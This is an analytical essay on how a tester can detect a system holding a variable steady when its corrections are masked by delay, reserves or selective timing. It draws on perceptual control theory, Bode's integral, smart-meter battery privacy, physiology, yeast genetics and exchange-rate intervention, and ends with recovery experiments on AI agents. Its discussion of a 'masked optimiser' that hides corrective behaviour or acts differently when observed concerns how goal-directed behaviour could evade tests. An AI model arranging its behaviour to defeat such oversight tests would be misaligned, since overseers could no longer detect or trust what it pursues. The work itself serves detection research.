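A system that holds a variable steady against a push has to oppose the push somehow, and the opposition is often easier to find than the recovery. Powers's test first compares the predicted effect of a push with the actual one, then looks for the opposition and the sensor it depends on. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) gives two rules for reading the results. If the push moves the variable about as far as predicted, the tester stops, because there is no sign of control. If the variable stays under control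 after the tester blocks a sensor, the tester has blocked the wrong one.

Powers's example is a life-sized statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it. If the tester finds an iron rod supporting it from behind, the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod. But the tester may instead find that the base tilts against each push by just enough to keep the statue upright. Wires lead from the motors in the base to a black box. Covering a nearby photocell turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists. Only when the tester disconnects four strain gauges in the base does a push tilt the statue. An angry groundskeeper then jumps out of the bushes, and Powers suggests that the tester may have discovered another control system.

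Looking for whatever opposes the push exposes most pre-absorption, including the baker's. With delay or spreading, the tester never begins that search, because the push has about its full predicted effect for as long as the tester watches and there is no sign of control. The mathematics in Powers (1978), *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, has the same limitation, because it assumes that the system settles quickly enough after a disturbance for the analysis to ignore the time it takes. That assumption is reasonable for Powers's experiments but may be false for a masked optimiser.

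In those experiments, a practised volunteer held a control stick and watched a cursor, a short bar of light on a screen. The cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and a smooth random disturbance that the volunteer couldn't see. Volunteers had to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen for a minute, and they typically kept it within about 2% of the full scale. The stick traced almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation usually above 0.99 in size. The cursor's correlation with either the stick or the disturbance was normally below 0.1. Kennaway's later simulated controller gave much the same pattern, so the erased correlations aren't limited to simulations.

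Powers then showed four cursors at once, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four by the same amount, two of them in the opposite direction to the others, and the volunteer chose one to hold still. Powers identified the chosen cursor by comparing how much each cursor varied with how much it should have varied if the stick and the disturbance were unrelated. For example, if the stick and the disturbance each have a variance of 100, the cursor should have a variance of about 200. A variance of 4 is far too low for that, so the stick must be cancelling the disturbance. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard stopped the volunteer from controlling it, while covering the others made no difference.

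This version suits a tester who can't push a system but can record its ordinary disturbances, which can't alert the system that it is being tested. But the record must be reasonably long, because in short runs some of the uncontrolled cursors also looked steadier, or less steady, than they should have. This effect almost disappeared in ten-minute runs.

A tester can also miss recovery by watching the wrong variable, even when nobody is masking anything. Powers found that volunteers could learn to hold other aspects of the display constant, such as keeping two cursors level with each other or three in a straight line. He counted at least sixteen aspects that a person could control with the one stick, though only one at a time. Someone keeping two cursors level lets both move up and down the screen. A tester who pushed one cursor and waited for it to return to its old height would see no recovery,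 because the person brings it back level with the other cursor, wherever that is.

Sometimes the corrective output reveals the target too. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet for every ten presses of a lever and keeps its intake at two pellets a minute by pressing 20 times a minute. If the experimenter adds a free pellet every two minutes, Powers's equations predict that the rat will press 15 times a minute and eat as much as before. A tester who measured only its intake would conclude that the free food had no effect. At two free pellets a minute the rat should stop pressing altogether, and Powers reports that this agrees with observation. A tester can therefore find the target intake by increasing the rate of free food until the rat stops pressing.

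The output reveals less about how a system works inside. In another experiment, Powers changed the link between stick and cursor so that the stick had a weaker effect near the centre of the screen. The volunteers adjusted their movements to suit the new link, and most didn't notice. Any good controller would have had to move the stick in nearly the same way, so the shape of the response reflected the equipment and not the person. Measuring the output can therefore show that a system is opposing one push without showing how strongly it would oppose another.

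### Bode's integral

A result in control theory seems to imply that a system that suppresses some disturbances must be detectable from its response to others. Engineers describe feedback by its sensitivity at each frequency, which is the effect a disturbance has with feedback divided by the effect it would have without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the effect, and a sensitivity above 1 means that feedback increases it.

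If L is the combined response of the controller and the thing it controls, going once round the loop, then the sensitivity is S = 1/(1 + L). Hendrik Bode's integral says that

∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = 0

where ω is the frequency. Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode Integral*, and Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, give versions with their conditions. The loop has to follow fixed linear rules and be stable. L must not contain anything that would run away by itself, and at high frequencies it has to fall at least as fast as 1/ω².

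Under these conditions, any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) reports that Gunter Stein called it the "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

This limit is of little use to a tester. Suppose that feedback reduces every disturbance below 1 radian per second to a tenth of its size. The logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so the higher frequencies have to contribute +2.3. If that total is spread evenly between 1 and 101 radians per second, disturbances there are amplified by only 2.3%, which would be very hard to detect. If the loop were too slow to act above 3 radians per second, the amplification would all have to fall between 1 and 3, and disturbances there would become about 3.2 times as large. A tester could notice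 that, but passive objects also amplify some frequencies, as a child's swing does when someone pushes it in time.

The conditions also exclude many kinds of masking. A shell has no feedback loop, a deadband isn't linear, and a system that waits for the window to close doesn't follow fixed rules. Even Kennaway's simplest controller fails to meet them, because its L falls only as fast as 1/ω. The integral for such a loop is negative, and this controller reduces disturbances at every frequency.

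If the controlled system is unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand, the integral is positive, which makes the waterbed effect worse. More importantly for masking, the controller can't delay its corrections for long. If an uncorrected deviation grows by 10% per step, it is 2.6 times as large after ten steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after a hundred. Someone who has kept a broom upright for a minute can't have been putting off the corrections until the observer left.

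### Hiding electricity use behind a battery

Research on smart electricity meters gives a more direct measure of how much slack can hide. A smart meter records a household's electricity use almost continuously, and someone with the record may be able to work out which appliances are on. With a battery, the household can draw a different amount from the grid than it uses, and the meter records only what it draws. Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, calculate how well the best charging policy can hide the household's demand. The demand corresponds to the push in a perturbation test, the meter reading to the watched variable, and the battery to the slack.

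They measure leakage in bits per step, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the household has a single appliance, which is on at random in half of all steps and uses one unit when on. Without a battery, the meter shows when the appliance is on, so one bit leaks per step.

In the next case, the household also has a battery that holds one unit. If it draws a unit whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full, ignoring the appliance, it hides almost nothing. An observer can tell from the meter reading whether the battery was empty or full at each step, and can reconstruct from the changes in its charge when the appliance was on. A better policy is to toss a coin whenever the household can either draw a unit or not, which is when the battery is empty and the appliance off, or the battery full and the appliance on. In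 the other two cases it has no choice. This policy leaks half a bit per step, and Li and colleagues prove that no policy leaks less.

They also calculate the leakage for a household with six appliances, each on half the time. Without a battery, the leakage is 2.33 bits, which is the full uncertainty in the household's demand.

| Household | Battery capacity (units) | Least possible leakage (bits per step) |
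|---|---|---|
| One appliance | 0 | 1 |
| One appliance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Six appliances | 0 | 2.33 |
| Six appliances | 5 | 0.46 |
| Six appliances | 6 | 0.38 |

A battery that holds less than the household's highest demand in a single step thus hides about 80% of the information. Larger batteries hide more, but no finite battery in these calculations hides everything. For demand spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit and a battery of capacity B, Li and colleagues show that leakage is at least ½ log₂(1 + 1/B²), and that a simple policy achieves 1/(2B ln 2). With B = 10, these are about 0.007 and 0.072 bits. Doubling the capacity halves the upper figure and roughly quarters the lower one. Li and colleagues do not determine where between these figures the best policy's leakage lies.

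When demand is independent from step to step, the best policy produces a meter record with the same statistical pattern as the demand itself, so it looks like the record of an ordinary household with no battery. A tester who looks for an unusually steady variable could therefore miss pre-absorption.

The battery can only move electricity from one time to another, though. Over any period, the total on the meter differs from the total demand by no more than the battery's capacity. With a capacity of 5 units, a thousand steps of readings give the average demand to within 0.005 units per step. A new appliance that uses one unit in every step would show on the meter after at most five steps, whatever the policy. Slack can therefore hide the timing of a perturbation, or all of a short one, but adding up the readings will reveal a lasting one.

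A gauge on the battery would remove the protection altogether, because demand is what the household drew from the grid minus what it added to the battery. The calculations assume that the observer has no such gauge, that the battery wastes no energy, and that demand follows a known random pattern. *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel* (2017) drops the last assumption and gives a policy that limits leakage for any random pattern of demand.

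An extra supply of energy makes hiding easier, because the metered energy no longer has to add up to the household's demand. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (2017) finds that leakage falls as the household gets more renewable energy, and that even a fairly small battery then performs almost as well as an infinite one. The paper also considers a utility that knows how much renewable energy the household receives. A tester therefore has reason to look for an unrecorded source of supply as well as a reserve.

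### Changing the test

A tester who suspects masking can watch for longer, push harder, repeat the push, vary its timing or measure something else. Each of these makes some mistakes less likely and others more likely.

The longer a tester watches, the more likely a system is to appear to return by chance. If the tester pushes a system with no gain 10 units away, and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the system has a 6% chance of being at least halfway back after ten steps and a 41% chance after 500. A long window is safer if the tester records the whole path or uses several runs.

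Pushing harder makes a small gain easier to see and takes a system out of its deadband, but an unusually large push is also easier to recognise as a test. A tester worried about selective masking may therefore need smaller, more ordinary pushes, which require more runs.

Repeated pushes average out the noise, and they can empty a reserve if they come faster than it refills. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester who runs twenty independent tests and treats any positive result as proof will wrongly find a goal in 64% of systems that have none. Combining the results into one test avoids this, but doesn't help if the system changes between pushes. An animal that learns to return after the tenth push may have had no such goal before the first.

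Pushing at random times is the best defence against a system that corrects only at certain times, but it can take many runs. The system with a deadline at step 1,000 starts to correct a push of 20 units at step 990. A tester who pushes it once per run, at a random moment, and then watches for ten steps will see it correct in about one run in fifty.

Measuring reserves and outputs can work after a single push, if the tester knows where to look. If a reserve falls and the system later refills it, that suggests a goal, though the tester may have to wait for the refill. The fall alone isn't enough, because a rain barrel also empties when someone opens the tap.

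| Change to the test | Masking it exposes | Price | False positives it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer window | Delay; spreading; late refilling of a reserve | Time, and more chance of unrelated disturbances | Random drift back towards the start; repairs by someone outside the system |
| Larger push | Spreading; deadbands; reserves too small for the push | Possible damage; may push the system out of its basin; easier to recognise as a test | Passive return, as with a spring; emergency responses that have nothing to do with the target |
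| Repeated push | Spreading, by averaging; reserves, if the pushes outpace refilling; selective masking that sometimes misses a test | Many runs; wear on the system | Learning during the test; false alarms that add up over separate tests |
| Random timing | Delay until a deadline or a routine correction; selective masking that relies on a known schedule | Many pushes that reveal nothing | Routine corrections that happen to follow a push |
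| Measuring reserves and outputs | Pre-absorption; spreading, if the output is less noisy than the watched variable | Access to the system, and a search for the right thing to measure | Passive stores that drain but never refill; outputs that respond to something else |

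## Measured cases from economies, bodies and cells

Doctors, geneticists and economists work with systems whose recovery is easy to miss, though they rarely discuss this in terms of goals. They have had to measure the corrective output, push the system harder or in a different place, or watch it for much longer to detect the recovery.

### Blood loss

When someone starts to bleed, their blood pressure can stay near normal for a while. *Compensatory reserve index during central hypovolemia and volume loading* lists the responses that keep it there. The heart beats faster and more strongly, blood vessels narrow, and veins send more of their blood to the heart. Hormones narrow the vessels further and help preserve fluid. If the bleeding continues, these responses eventually fail, and the heart slows, the vessels widen and the pressure falls. A medic who measures only blood pressure may therefore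 be unable to tell a patient who has lost little blood from one who is close to collapse.

Researchers can't safely bleed volunteers to that point, so they use suction. The volunteer lies with the lower half of the body in a chamber sealed at the waist, and a pump lowers the air pressure inside, which draws blood away from the heart and towards the legs. According to *AI-Enabled Advanced Development for Assessing Low Circulating Blood Volume*, comparisons with real bleeding suggest that 30, 60 and 90 mmHg of suction correspond to a 70 kg person losing about 450, 1,000 and 1,600 ml of blood.

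These experiments led to a measure called the compensatory reserve, which *An Explainable Machine-Learning Model for Compensatory Reserve Measurement* defines as

reserve = 1 − (blood lost so far) / (blood loss at which this person's compensation fails)

The second volume differs from person to person. The table applies the formula to two imaginary people of the same weight. Compensation fails at 1,600 ml in one and at 1,200 ml in the other.

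| Suction (mmHg) | Equivalent blood loss (ml) | Reserve left, failure at 1,600 ml | Reserve left, failure at 1,200 ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 450 | 72% | 63% |
| 60 | 1,000 | 38% | 17% |
| 90 | 1,600 | 0% | already failed |

After losing a litre, both might still have normal blood pressure, but one is 600 ml from collapse and the other only 200 ml.

In an emergency nobody knows either volume, but the reserve can be estimated from the pressure wave that each heartbeat sends through the arteries, because compensation changes the wave's shape. *Verification and Validation of Lower Body Negative Pressure* describes an algorithm that learned to estimate the reserve from more than 650,000 recordings of these waves, based on suction experiments with 201 people. US regulators have cleared the algorithm for tracking changes in a patient's blood volume. More recent work, such as *Validation of a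 Wearable Photoplethysmography-Based Sensor for Compensatory Reserve Measurement Monitoring*, tests wearable sensors for the same purpose.

This is less direct than looking in the baker's storeroom. *Real-Time Comparison of Machine Learning-Enabled Devices for Measuring Compensatory Reserve Status* acknowledges that there is no direct physiological measure of the reserve. The algorithms learn from a calculated value, 1 minus the ratio of the current suction to the most the volunteer could tolerate. The calculation assumes that the volume of blood displaced rises in proportion to the suction. An algorithm could reproduce that value very accurately and still be somewhat wrong about a patient who is actually bleeding.

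Measuring a single output, such as heart rate, can also mislead. *Variability in integration of mechanisms associated with high tolerance to progressive reductions* reports that people who tolerate more blood loss tend to have higher heart rates and narrower vessels during the suction test. A fast heartbeat may therefore reflect strong compensation, while a slow one may mean that there is nothing to correct or that compensation has just failed.

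Physiologists say these responses are "aimed at" preserving blood pressure, so they attribute some kind of target to the body. But the responses mask the bleeding from a medic only because the medic happens to measure blood pressure.

### Yeast with missing genes

In 2002, a consortium of laboratories released a collection of yeast strains, each lacking one gene. According to *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, the collection let researchers test how removing each gene affected almost any aspect of yeast biology that they could measure on a large scale. In the simplest test, the perturbation is the removal of the gene and the measured variable is the strain's growth.

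Many of the deletion strains grow about as well as ordinary yeast in rich medium, a broth that supplies most of what the cells need. But Maureen Hillenmeyer and others reported in 2008 that most deletions affect growth under some other condition, such as exposure to a drug. *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function* (Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues, 2010) used this kind of growth data to study what genes do and how drugs act.

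Deleting a gene may have no effect in rich medium because the medium makes the gene unnecessary. For example, a cell that can't make a certain amino acid can still grow while the medium supplies it. Nothing inside the cell has compensated for the deletion, and growth stops once the supply runs out. Alternatively, a second gene may do the same job. Changing the medium may then make no difference, and the experimenter has to delete both genes to see an effect.

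Suppose that deleting one gene leaves growth at 98% of normal and deleting another leaves it at 95%. If the genes act independently, deleting both should leave growth at about 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. If it falls to 40% instead, each gene was probably compensating for the loss of the other. Geneticists call this a genetic interaction. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022) reviews the experiments that look for such interactions. Some measure features inside the cell as well as growth, which could reveal a change even when growth stays the same.

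The number of combinations soon becomes a problem. With 5,000 genes, there are about 12.5 million pairs to test, and nearly 21 billion sets of three if a gene might have a second backup.

Testing genes under many conditions produces more false positives, as does testing a system with repeated pushes, so a claim that nearly every gene matters in at least one condition is only as reliable as its correction for the number of tests.

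The yeast could do all this without having a goal of replacing lost genes. The second gene may have been equally active before the deletion, in which case growth never fell and so did not recover. An experimenter could test whether the cell responds to the loss by checking whether the second gene becomes more active after the first is deleted. Even that would be a fairly modest kind of regulation, and it would not show whether the cell could make up for losing any other gene.

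### Real exchange rates

Economists can rarely choose the size of a shock, so they mostly study those that occur. They have spent decades studying whether real exchange rates return to an equilibrium. A real exchange rate compares the price levels of two countries after converting both into one currency. If the same goods cost £100 in Britain and the equivalent of £120 in the United States, traders can profit by buying them in Britain to sell in the United States, and enough of this trade should close the gap. When there is no gap, economists say that purchasing power parity holds.

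Trading costs create a deadband around parity. If shipping goods abroad and selling them there costs 10% of their value, nobody gains by exploiting an 8% price gap.

Early unit-root tests did not detect real exchange rates returning to their long-run level. That result was weak, as Sarno and Taylor (2002) explain in a survey of this research. Even if a rate closed 17.5% of the gap every year, an economist would need about 75 years of annual data for a better-than-even chance of detecting the movement, and the major currencies have floated only since 1973. Monthly data would not solve the problem, because the test's power depends mainly on the number of years covered and much less on how often the rate is recorded.

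Some economists therefore used longer records. Two centuries of data on the pound against the dollar and the franc show a return, although they cover several very different monetary systems. Others tested several currencies together, which increases power but makes a positive result harder to interpret. Sarno and Taylor describe simulations with four series, of which three were random walks and one returned to its mean. When the returning series closed at least 10% of its gap from the mean each quarter, the joint test gave a positive result in more than 95% of runs. That result correctly indicated that not all four series were random walks, but anyone who took it as evidence that every series returned to its mean would have been wrong about three of them.

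The studies that did find a return put its half-life at three to five years. The economist Kenneth Rogoff called this a puzzle. The return seemed too slow because most short-run movements in exchange rates appear to come from monetary shocks, whose effects should fade once wages and prices have adjusted.

Taylor, Peel and Sarno (2001), in *Nonlinear Mean-Reversion in Real Exchange Rates*, suggested that the earlier studies had averaged over two kinds of behaviour. They fitted a model to four real exchange rates against the dollar since 1973 in which the gain increases with the deviation x. Because different goods have different trading costs, the pull towards equilibrium strengthens gradually instead of starting at a sharp edge. In the simplest version of such a model, the gain is

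k(x) = 1 − e^(−θx²)

where θ determines how quickly the pull strengthens. Take θ = 1 for illustration, with monthly steps. The gain is then about 0.04% at a deviation of 0.02 (roughly 2%), 1% at 0.1 and 8.6% at 0.3. Without any noise, a deviation of 0.3 would take 16 months to halve, but a deviation of 0.1 would take more than twelve years. Actual half-lives for small deviations are shorter than this suggests, because new shocks keep moving the rate to where the pull is stronger.

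In the fitted models, only small shocks that began near equilibrium consistently had half-lives of three to five years. For the dollar against the German mark and the pound, even shocks of 1% to 5% had half-lives of less than three years, and larger shocks faded faster. A single half-life therefore describes these exchange rates poorly, because the half-life depends on both the size of the shock and the starting point.

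Sarno and Taylor conclude that a test may fail to find an exchange rate returning to equilibrium because the rate has stayed close to it, where there is little pull to detect. A tester who saw no correction might then wrongly infer that there was no equilibrium.

Juvenal and Taylor (2008), in *Threshold Adjustment in Deviations from the Law of One Price*, fitted models with a sharp-edged band to 16 sectors in nine European countries and also found much faster adjustment than three to five years. But trading costs are only one possible explanation for the puzzle. Prices of different goods may adjust at different speeds, which can make the average look unusually slow and may be hard to distinguish from a deadband. The equilibrium may also move. When one study allowed it to shift over 200 years, the half-life for the dollar against the pound fell to as little as two and a half years.

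*Real Exchange Rates Over the Past Two Centuries* (Lothian and Taylor, 2006) gives three possible reasons why the real exchange rate is pulled back more strongly the further it is from equilibrium: more trade in goods, growing agreement among currency traders about where the rate should go, and intervention by governments. Goods traders want a profit and may not know what the real exchange rate is. If their trade explains the return, the rate has an equilibrium that nobody is aiming for. Governments sometimes do aim for a particular exchange rate, and they don't always say so.

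### Currencies that only officially float

A government that floats its currency lets the market set the exchange rate. In a textbook float, the central bank doesn't buy or sell foreign currency to influence that rate. In *Fear of Floating*, a 2000 draft of a paper published in 2002, Calvo and Reinhart checked whether governments that claimed to float really did. They compared monthly data from 39 countries between 1970 and 1999, covering 154 exchange-rate arrangements, with the International Monetary Fund's official labels, which relied on governments' own descriptions of their policies.

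| Exchange rate or official label | Chance that the rate moves by less than 2.5% in a month |
|---|---|
| US dollar against German mark | 59% |
| US dollar against Japanese yen | 61% |
| Floating (average) | 79% |
| Managed floating (average) | 88% |
| Limited flexibility (average) | 92% |
| Pegged (average) | 95% |

Bolivia, Canada and India all claimed to let their currencies float during the periods studied, but their figures were between 94% and 96%, about the same as for a typical pegged currency.

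These currencies might have stayed steady only because nothing disturbed them. To check, Calvo and Reinhart looked at the prices of the main commodities that these countries exported. If a floating currency had absorbed the shocks, it would have fallen when the dollar price of a country's exports fell, keeping their local-currency price fairly steady. Instead, among the floaters, local-currency commodity prices had a 38% chance of moving by more than 5% in a month, compared with 9% for exchange rates. Shocks were therefore common, and exchange rates had not absorbed them.

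A central bank can support its currency by selling foreign currency reserves or raising interest rates, and the correction appeared in both. Japan's reserves had a 74% chance of changing by less than 2.5% in a month. The figure was 28% for Mexico and 6% for South Korea after the 1997 crisis. The average for all declared floaters is 16% in the draft and about 34% in the published version, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but both averages are far below Japan's figure. Interest rates in the United States had an 82% chance of moving by no more than half a percentage point in a month, compared with 9% in Mexico while its currency was officially floating.

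The evidence from timing is weaker. In two thirds of cases, reserves tended to fall in the same month as the currency, as they would if central banks were resisting the fall. But Calvo and Reinhart found that reserves systematically tended to fall after the currency weakened in only about a fifth of cases. If a central bank responds within hours, monthly data may be too coarse to show which came first.

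Several governments intervened in ways that did not show up in their reserves. Ireland used lines of credit during the European currency crisis of 1992–93, and Thailand borrowed dollars in the futures market in 1997. Someone who watched only published reserves would have underestimated how hard these governments were defending their currencies. In Egypt and Kenya, by contrast, tight financial regulation limited the movement of money across the border, and both exchange rates and interest rates stayed steady. The regulation worked rather like Ashby's tortoiseshell, so the central banks had less to correct and economists had less intervention to detect.

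Later research supports the general finding that official labels were unreliable. Reinhart and Rogoff (2004), in *The Modern History of Exchange Rate Arrangements*, reclassified the currencies of 153 countries using exchange rates from parallel markets, where people traded currency outside the official system. They judged the International Monetary Fund's labels to be "only a little better than random". *Classifying Exchange Rate Regimes* finds that declared and actual policies have since gradually converged.

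### Slack without an intention to mislead

Of these cases, the declared floats come closest to deliberate concealment, because governments said they were letting their currencies float while intervening to steady them. But Calvo and Reinhart's reasons for steadying a currency have little to do with misleading economists. Many of these countries had debts in dollars, which become harder to repay when the local currency falls, and a falling currency also raised their inflation more than it would in a richer country. These reasons explain why governments intervened, but not why they claimed to float. Thailand may well have wanted to hide how few dollars it had left, but probably from speculators betting against its currency.

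The other cases involve no motive to mislead. Veins hold blood, cells have spare genes and shipping goods costs money whether or not anyone is testing. These cases show that slack and tolerance can make a regulated system fail a simple recovery test in practice, and that a tester can often still detect the regulation by measuring outputs or applying a larger perturbation. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because they include only systems in which somebody eventually found the correction. Nobody has a list of the systems that still look unregulated, or knows how many of them are in fact unregulated.

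To show that a system arranges its slack so that observers misread it, a researcher would need to find that the slack changes when the system is observed. For example, a central bank might borrow dollars on the last day of each month, just before it reports its reserves, and return them the next day. Daily figures would reveal this, but monthly figures like those Calvo and Reinhart used could not.

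## Recovery experiments on AI agents

AI agents are easier to perturb than currencies or patients. A researcher can save an agent's exact state, introduce an error and run the agent from there as often as the budget allows, with or without help. Researchers can therefore often learn something about why an agent fails to recover.

### Errors on a desktop

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested agents that operate a computer with a keyboard and mouse, doing jobs such as changing the font throughout a document. Their method, RETRACE, uses tasks from two existing benchmarks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. It has four steps:

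1. The agent completes a task. The researchers replay its recorded actions three times and keep the recording only if the task succeeds every time.
2. They choose a point partway through the recording as the target state, and replay the actions up to that point.
3. The same model, now with instructions to go off course, takes a wrong step. In a harder version it takes up to five.
4. The agent takes over again with a limited number of steps. It can see the history so far, including the error.

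To decide whether the agent has recovered, the researchers replay the remaining actions from the original recording, starting from the state the agent reached. If that state is the same as the target, those actions should complete the task. The final screenshot must also match the target almost exactly. A screenshot alone wouldn't be enough, because a hidden settings file can change without changing what's on the screen.

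In one condition, the agent continues with its usual instructions. This table shows the share of OSWorld cases in which it returned to the target state under different step limits.

| Agent | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
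| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |

In the other condition, the researchers told the agent to return to the target state and showed it a screenshot of that state. This raised recovery by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. Bang and colleagues call this an increase of more than an order of magnitude, but that can't be true of every agent and step limit, since ten times 27% is more than 100%. The ten-step figures in the table average 5.2%. If the average increase applied to them, directed recovery would be about 23%, between four and five times as high.

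Even the smaller figure shows that many of the unprompted failures were not due to inability. The three general-purpose models at the top of the table gained most from being told to return. By contrast, EvoCUA, which had extra training on computer tasks, recovered from a one-step error on OSWorld in less than 5% of cases even when directed to, whatever settings the researchers tried. On WindowsAgentArena it recovered in 14% to 20%. The paper suggests that training only on recordings that move forwards through a task may weaken an agent's ability to go back.

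The two conditions differ in more than the agent's willingness to recover. The directed agent also learns that something has gone wrong and what the screen should look like, while an undirected agent has to notice the error first. The undirected agent's written reasoning seldom resembled an attempt to recover, so it probably didn't often try and fail. But it may have overlooked the mistake, or noticed it and seen no need to go back, and neither would mean it was hiding anything.

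### Returning to the task or to an earlier state

The three general-purpose models did worse when they had more steps, even though extra steps might be expected to give an agent more time to recover. Bang and colleagues take this as further evidence that agents struggle to restore earlier states. Another likely reason is that passing depends on the state in which the agent finishes. Suppose an agent is about to open the font menu when the push opens the wrong menu. It might close that menu in one step, which returns it to the target state, and then change the font. It could pass if the test ended after two steps, but it would fail after ten because it would have left the target state.

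This resembles the delivery vehicle that reached home without recovering the containers it had dropped. The user asked the agent for a new font, not to restore an earlier screen. A low score therefore shows that agents rarely return to an earlier state. It is weaker evidence that they have stopped pursuing the task.

Going back isn't always worthwhile either. In a separate experiment on complete OSWorld tasks, a detector started a directed recovery when it found an error. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% with the best of four recovery methods. With one of the other methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6% and UI-TARS's from 17.3% to 15.7%. These last three comparisons rest on two runs each, and the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. But an agent that is bad at retracing its steps could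 easily make things worse by trying, so it might do better to carry on from the error.

The criterion matched human judgement fairly well. The researchers asked people to decide cases in which RETRACE disagreed with simpler ways of judging recovery. People sided with RETRACE 82% of the time against a version without the screenshot check, 63% of the time against a version without the replay, and only 54% of the time against a language model acting as judge.

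### A second look at the room

Showing an agent an earlier state helps it partly by giving it information. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of information separately in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. Their agent, based on the language model Qwen3-14B, does household tasks in a text-only simulation called ALFWorld. After each action, a harness, the software that connects a model to its surroundings, gives the agent a description of what it can see.

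A quarter of the way through a task, the harness shows the agent an outdated description of the room, usually from two actions earlier. The room doesn't change. The researchers then make two copies of the run from the same state. In one copy the agent continues without help, and in the other the harness looks again and gives the agent the current description, which is called a "refresh". The refresh comes 0, 1, 2 or 4 actions after the false description. For comparison, the researchers also refresh runs in which the description was correct all along.

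A rescue is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a harm is one that succeeds only without it. The average effect of a refresh is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so the same average can come from a few reliable rescues or from many rescues and nearly as many harms. These are the results for a refresh after one action, in 93 tasks that the agent had completed without interference.

| Outcome | Outdated description | Correct description |
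|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without refresh | 59 | 87 |
| Rescue | 15 | 0 |
| Harm | 4 | 6 |
| Fails with or without refresh | 15 | 0 |

After the outdated description, the agent completed 63 of the 93 tasks without a refresh (the sum of the first and third rows), so it usually coped with the perturbation. With one refresh, it completed half of the 30 tasks it had failed. As with the desktop agents, failing a task without help often didn't mean that the agent was unable to complete it.

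The timing made little difference. An immediate refresh had an effect 14.0 percentage points better after an outdated description than after a correct one. At delays of 1, 2 and 4 actions, the gap was 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points. These estimates are rough; the 95% interval for the immediate refresh runs from about 2 to 25 points. A second set of 89 tasks gave gaps between 9.0 and 14.6 points. When the researchers added tasks that the agent had failed even without interference, the gap was 10.4 points in the first set and 4.0 in the second, and the second figure could easily be due to chance.

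There is no clear sign that a refresh became less useful within four actions. If the same were true of an agent's own corrections, the agent could make them a few actions late and lose little. The experiment can't show whether any agent does this, because the harness decides when to refresh and restores the correct view of the room for the agent, much as the attendant returns the shopping trolley.

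The correct view may not even have been what helped. In a further experiment with 67 tasks, a refresh four actions after an outdated description raised success by 13.4 points. When the harness fetched the current view but hid it from the agent, success still rose by 10.5 points, and this rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh had rescued. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan without fetching the view raised success by only 1.5 points. Most of these rescues therefore didn't require giving the agent the missing information, though a tester who saw only the full refresh would naturally conclude that they did.

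Xiao and colleagues also trained a simple rule to predict when a refresh would be worth the risk. Over 300 runs, the rule rescued 11 tasks and harmed 2, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It never intervened when the description was correct.

### Undoing a robot's work

In a physical experiment, a person can keep pushing after the task seems to be over. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own model, also called PRTS, with two earlier ones, π0 and π0.5. All three control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. PRTS learns both to copy demonstrations and to estimate how likely an action is to lead to the goal in the instruction.

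One task was to put a block in a particular place. A person moved the block before the robot grasped it, took it away while the robot was carrying it, and moved it back to the start after the robot had put it down. PRTS followed the block when it moved, stopped when it disappeared, and repeated the whole task when it was moved back to the start. π0 largely ignored the changes and continued the same sequence of movements. π0.5 could follow a moved block or retry a grasp, but it often treated the task as finished after the person had undone it.

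Without interference, π0 would look much more goal-directed than this. On a standard set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, it succeeded 94.2% of the time. On a variant that kept the scene but asked for a different object, π0 never succeeded, π0.5 succeeded 0.8% of the time, and PRTS succeeded 31.5% of the time, so even PRTS usually failed when the instruction was new. π0's drop from 94.2% to zero supports the view that it had mostly learned sequences of movements that happened to end in the right place.

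The evidence on recovery itself is thin. The team that built PRTS ran about five trials for each of four tasks, and the paper presents them as qualitative tests without a table of success rates. A robot that recovered only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials of a task about one time in twenty.

π0.5's failures are also open to interpretation. An instruction to put a block somewhere could mean getting it there once or making sure that it stays there. On the first reading π0.5 had already finished when the person moved the block back, and had no reason to start again. Its failure to return would then show only that it had an achievement goal where the tester expected a maintenance goal. That excuse doesn't work for π0 when someone moves the block before the first grasp.

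PRTS's estimate of progress might give testers something to measure besides the robot's movements. In one recorded demonstration of putting shoes in a box, the estimate rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 when the box was nearly shut. When the same recording was paired with an instruction about objects that weren't there, the estimate stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. If the estimate fell when someone took a shoe out, a tester could detect the model's response to the setback before the arm moved. Nobody took a shoe out in this demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the estimate would fall.

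### Changing the grid and changing the activations

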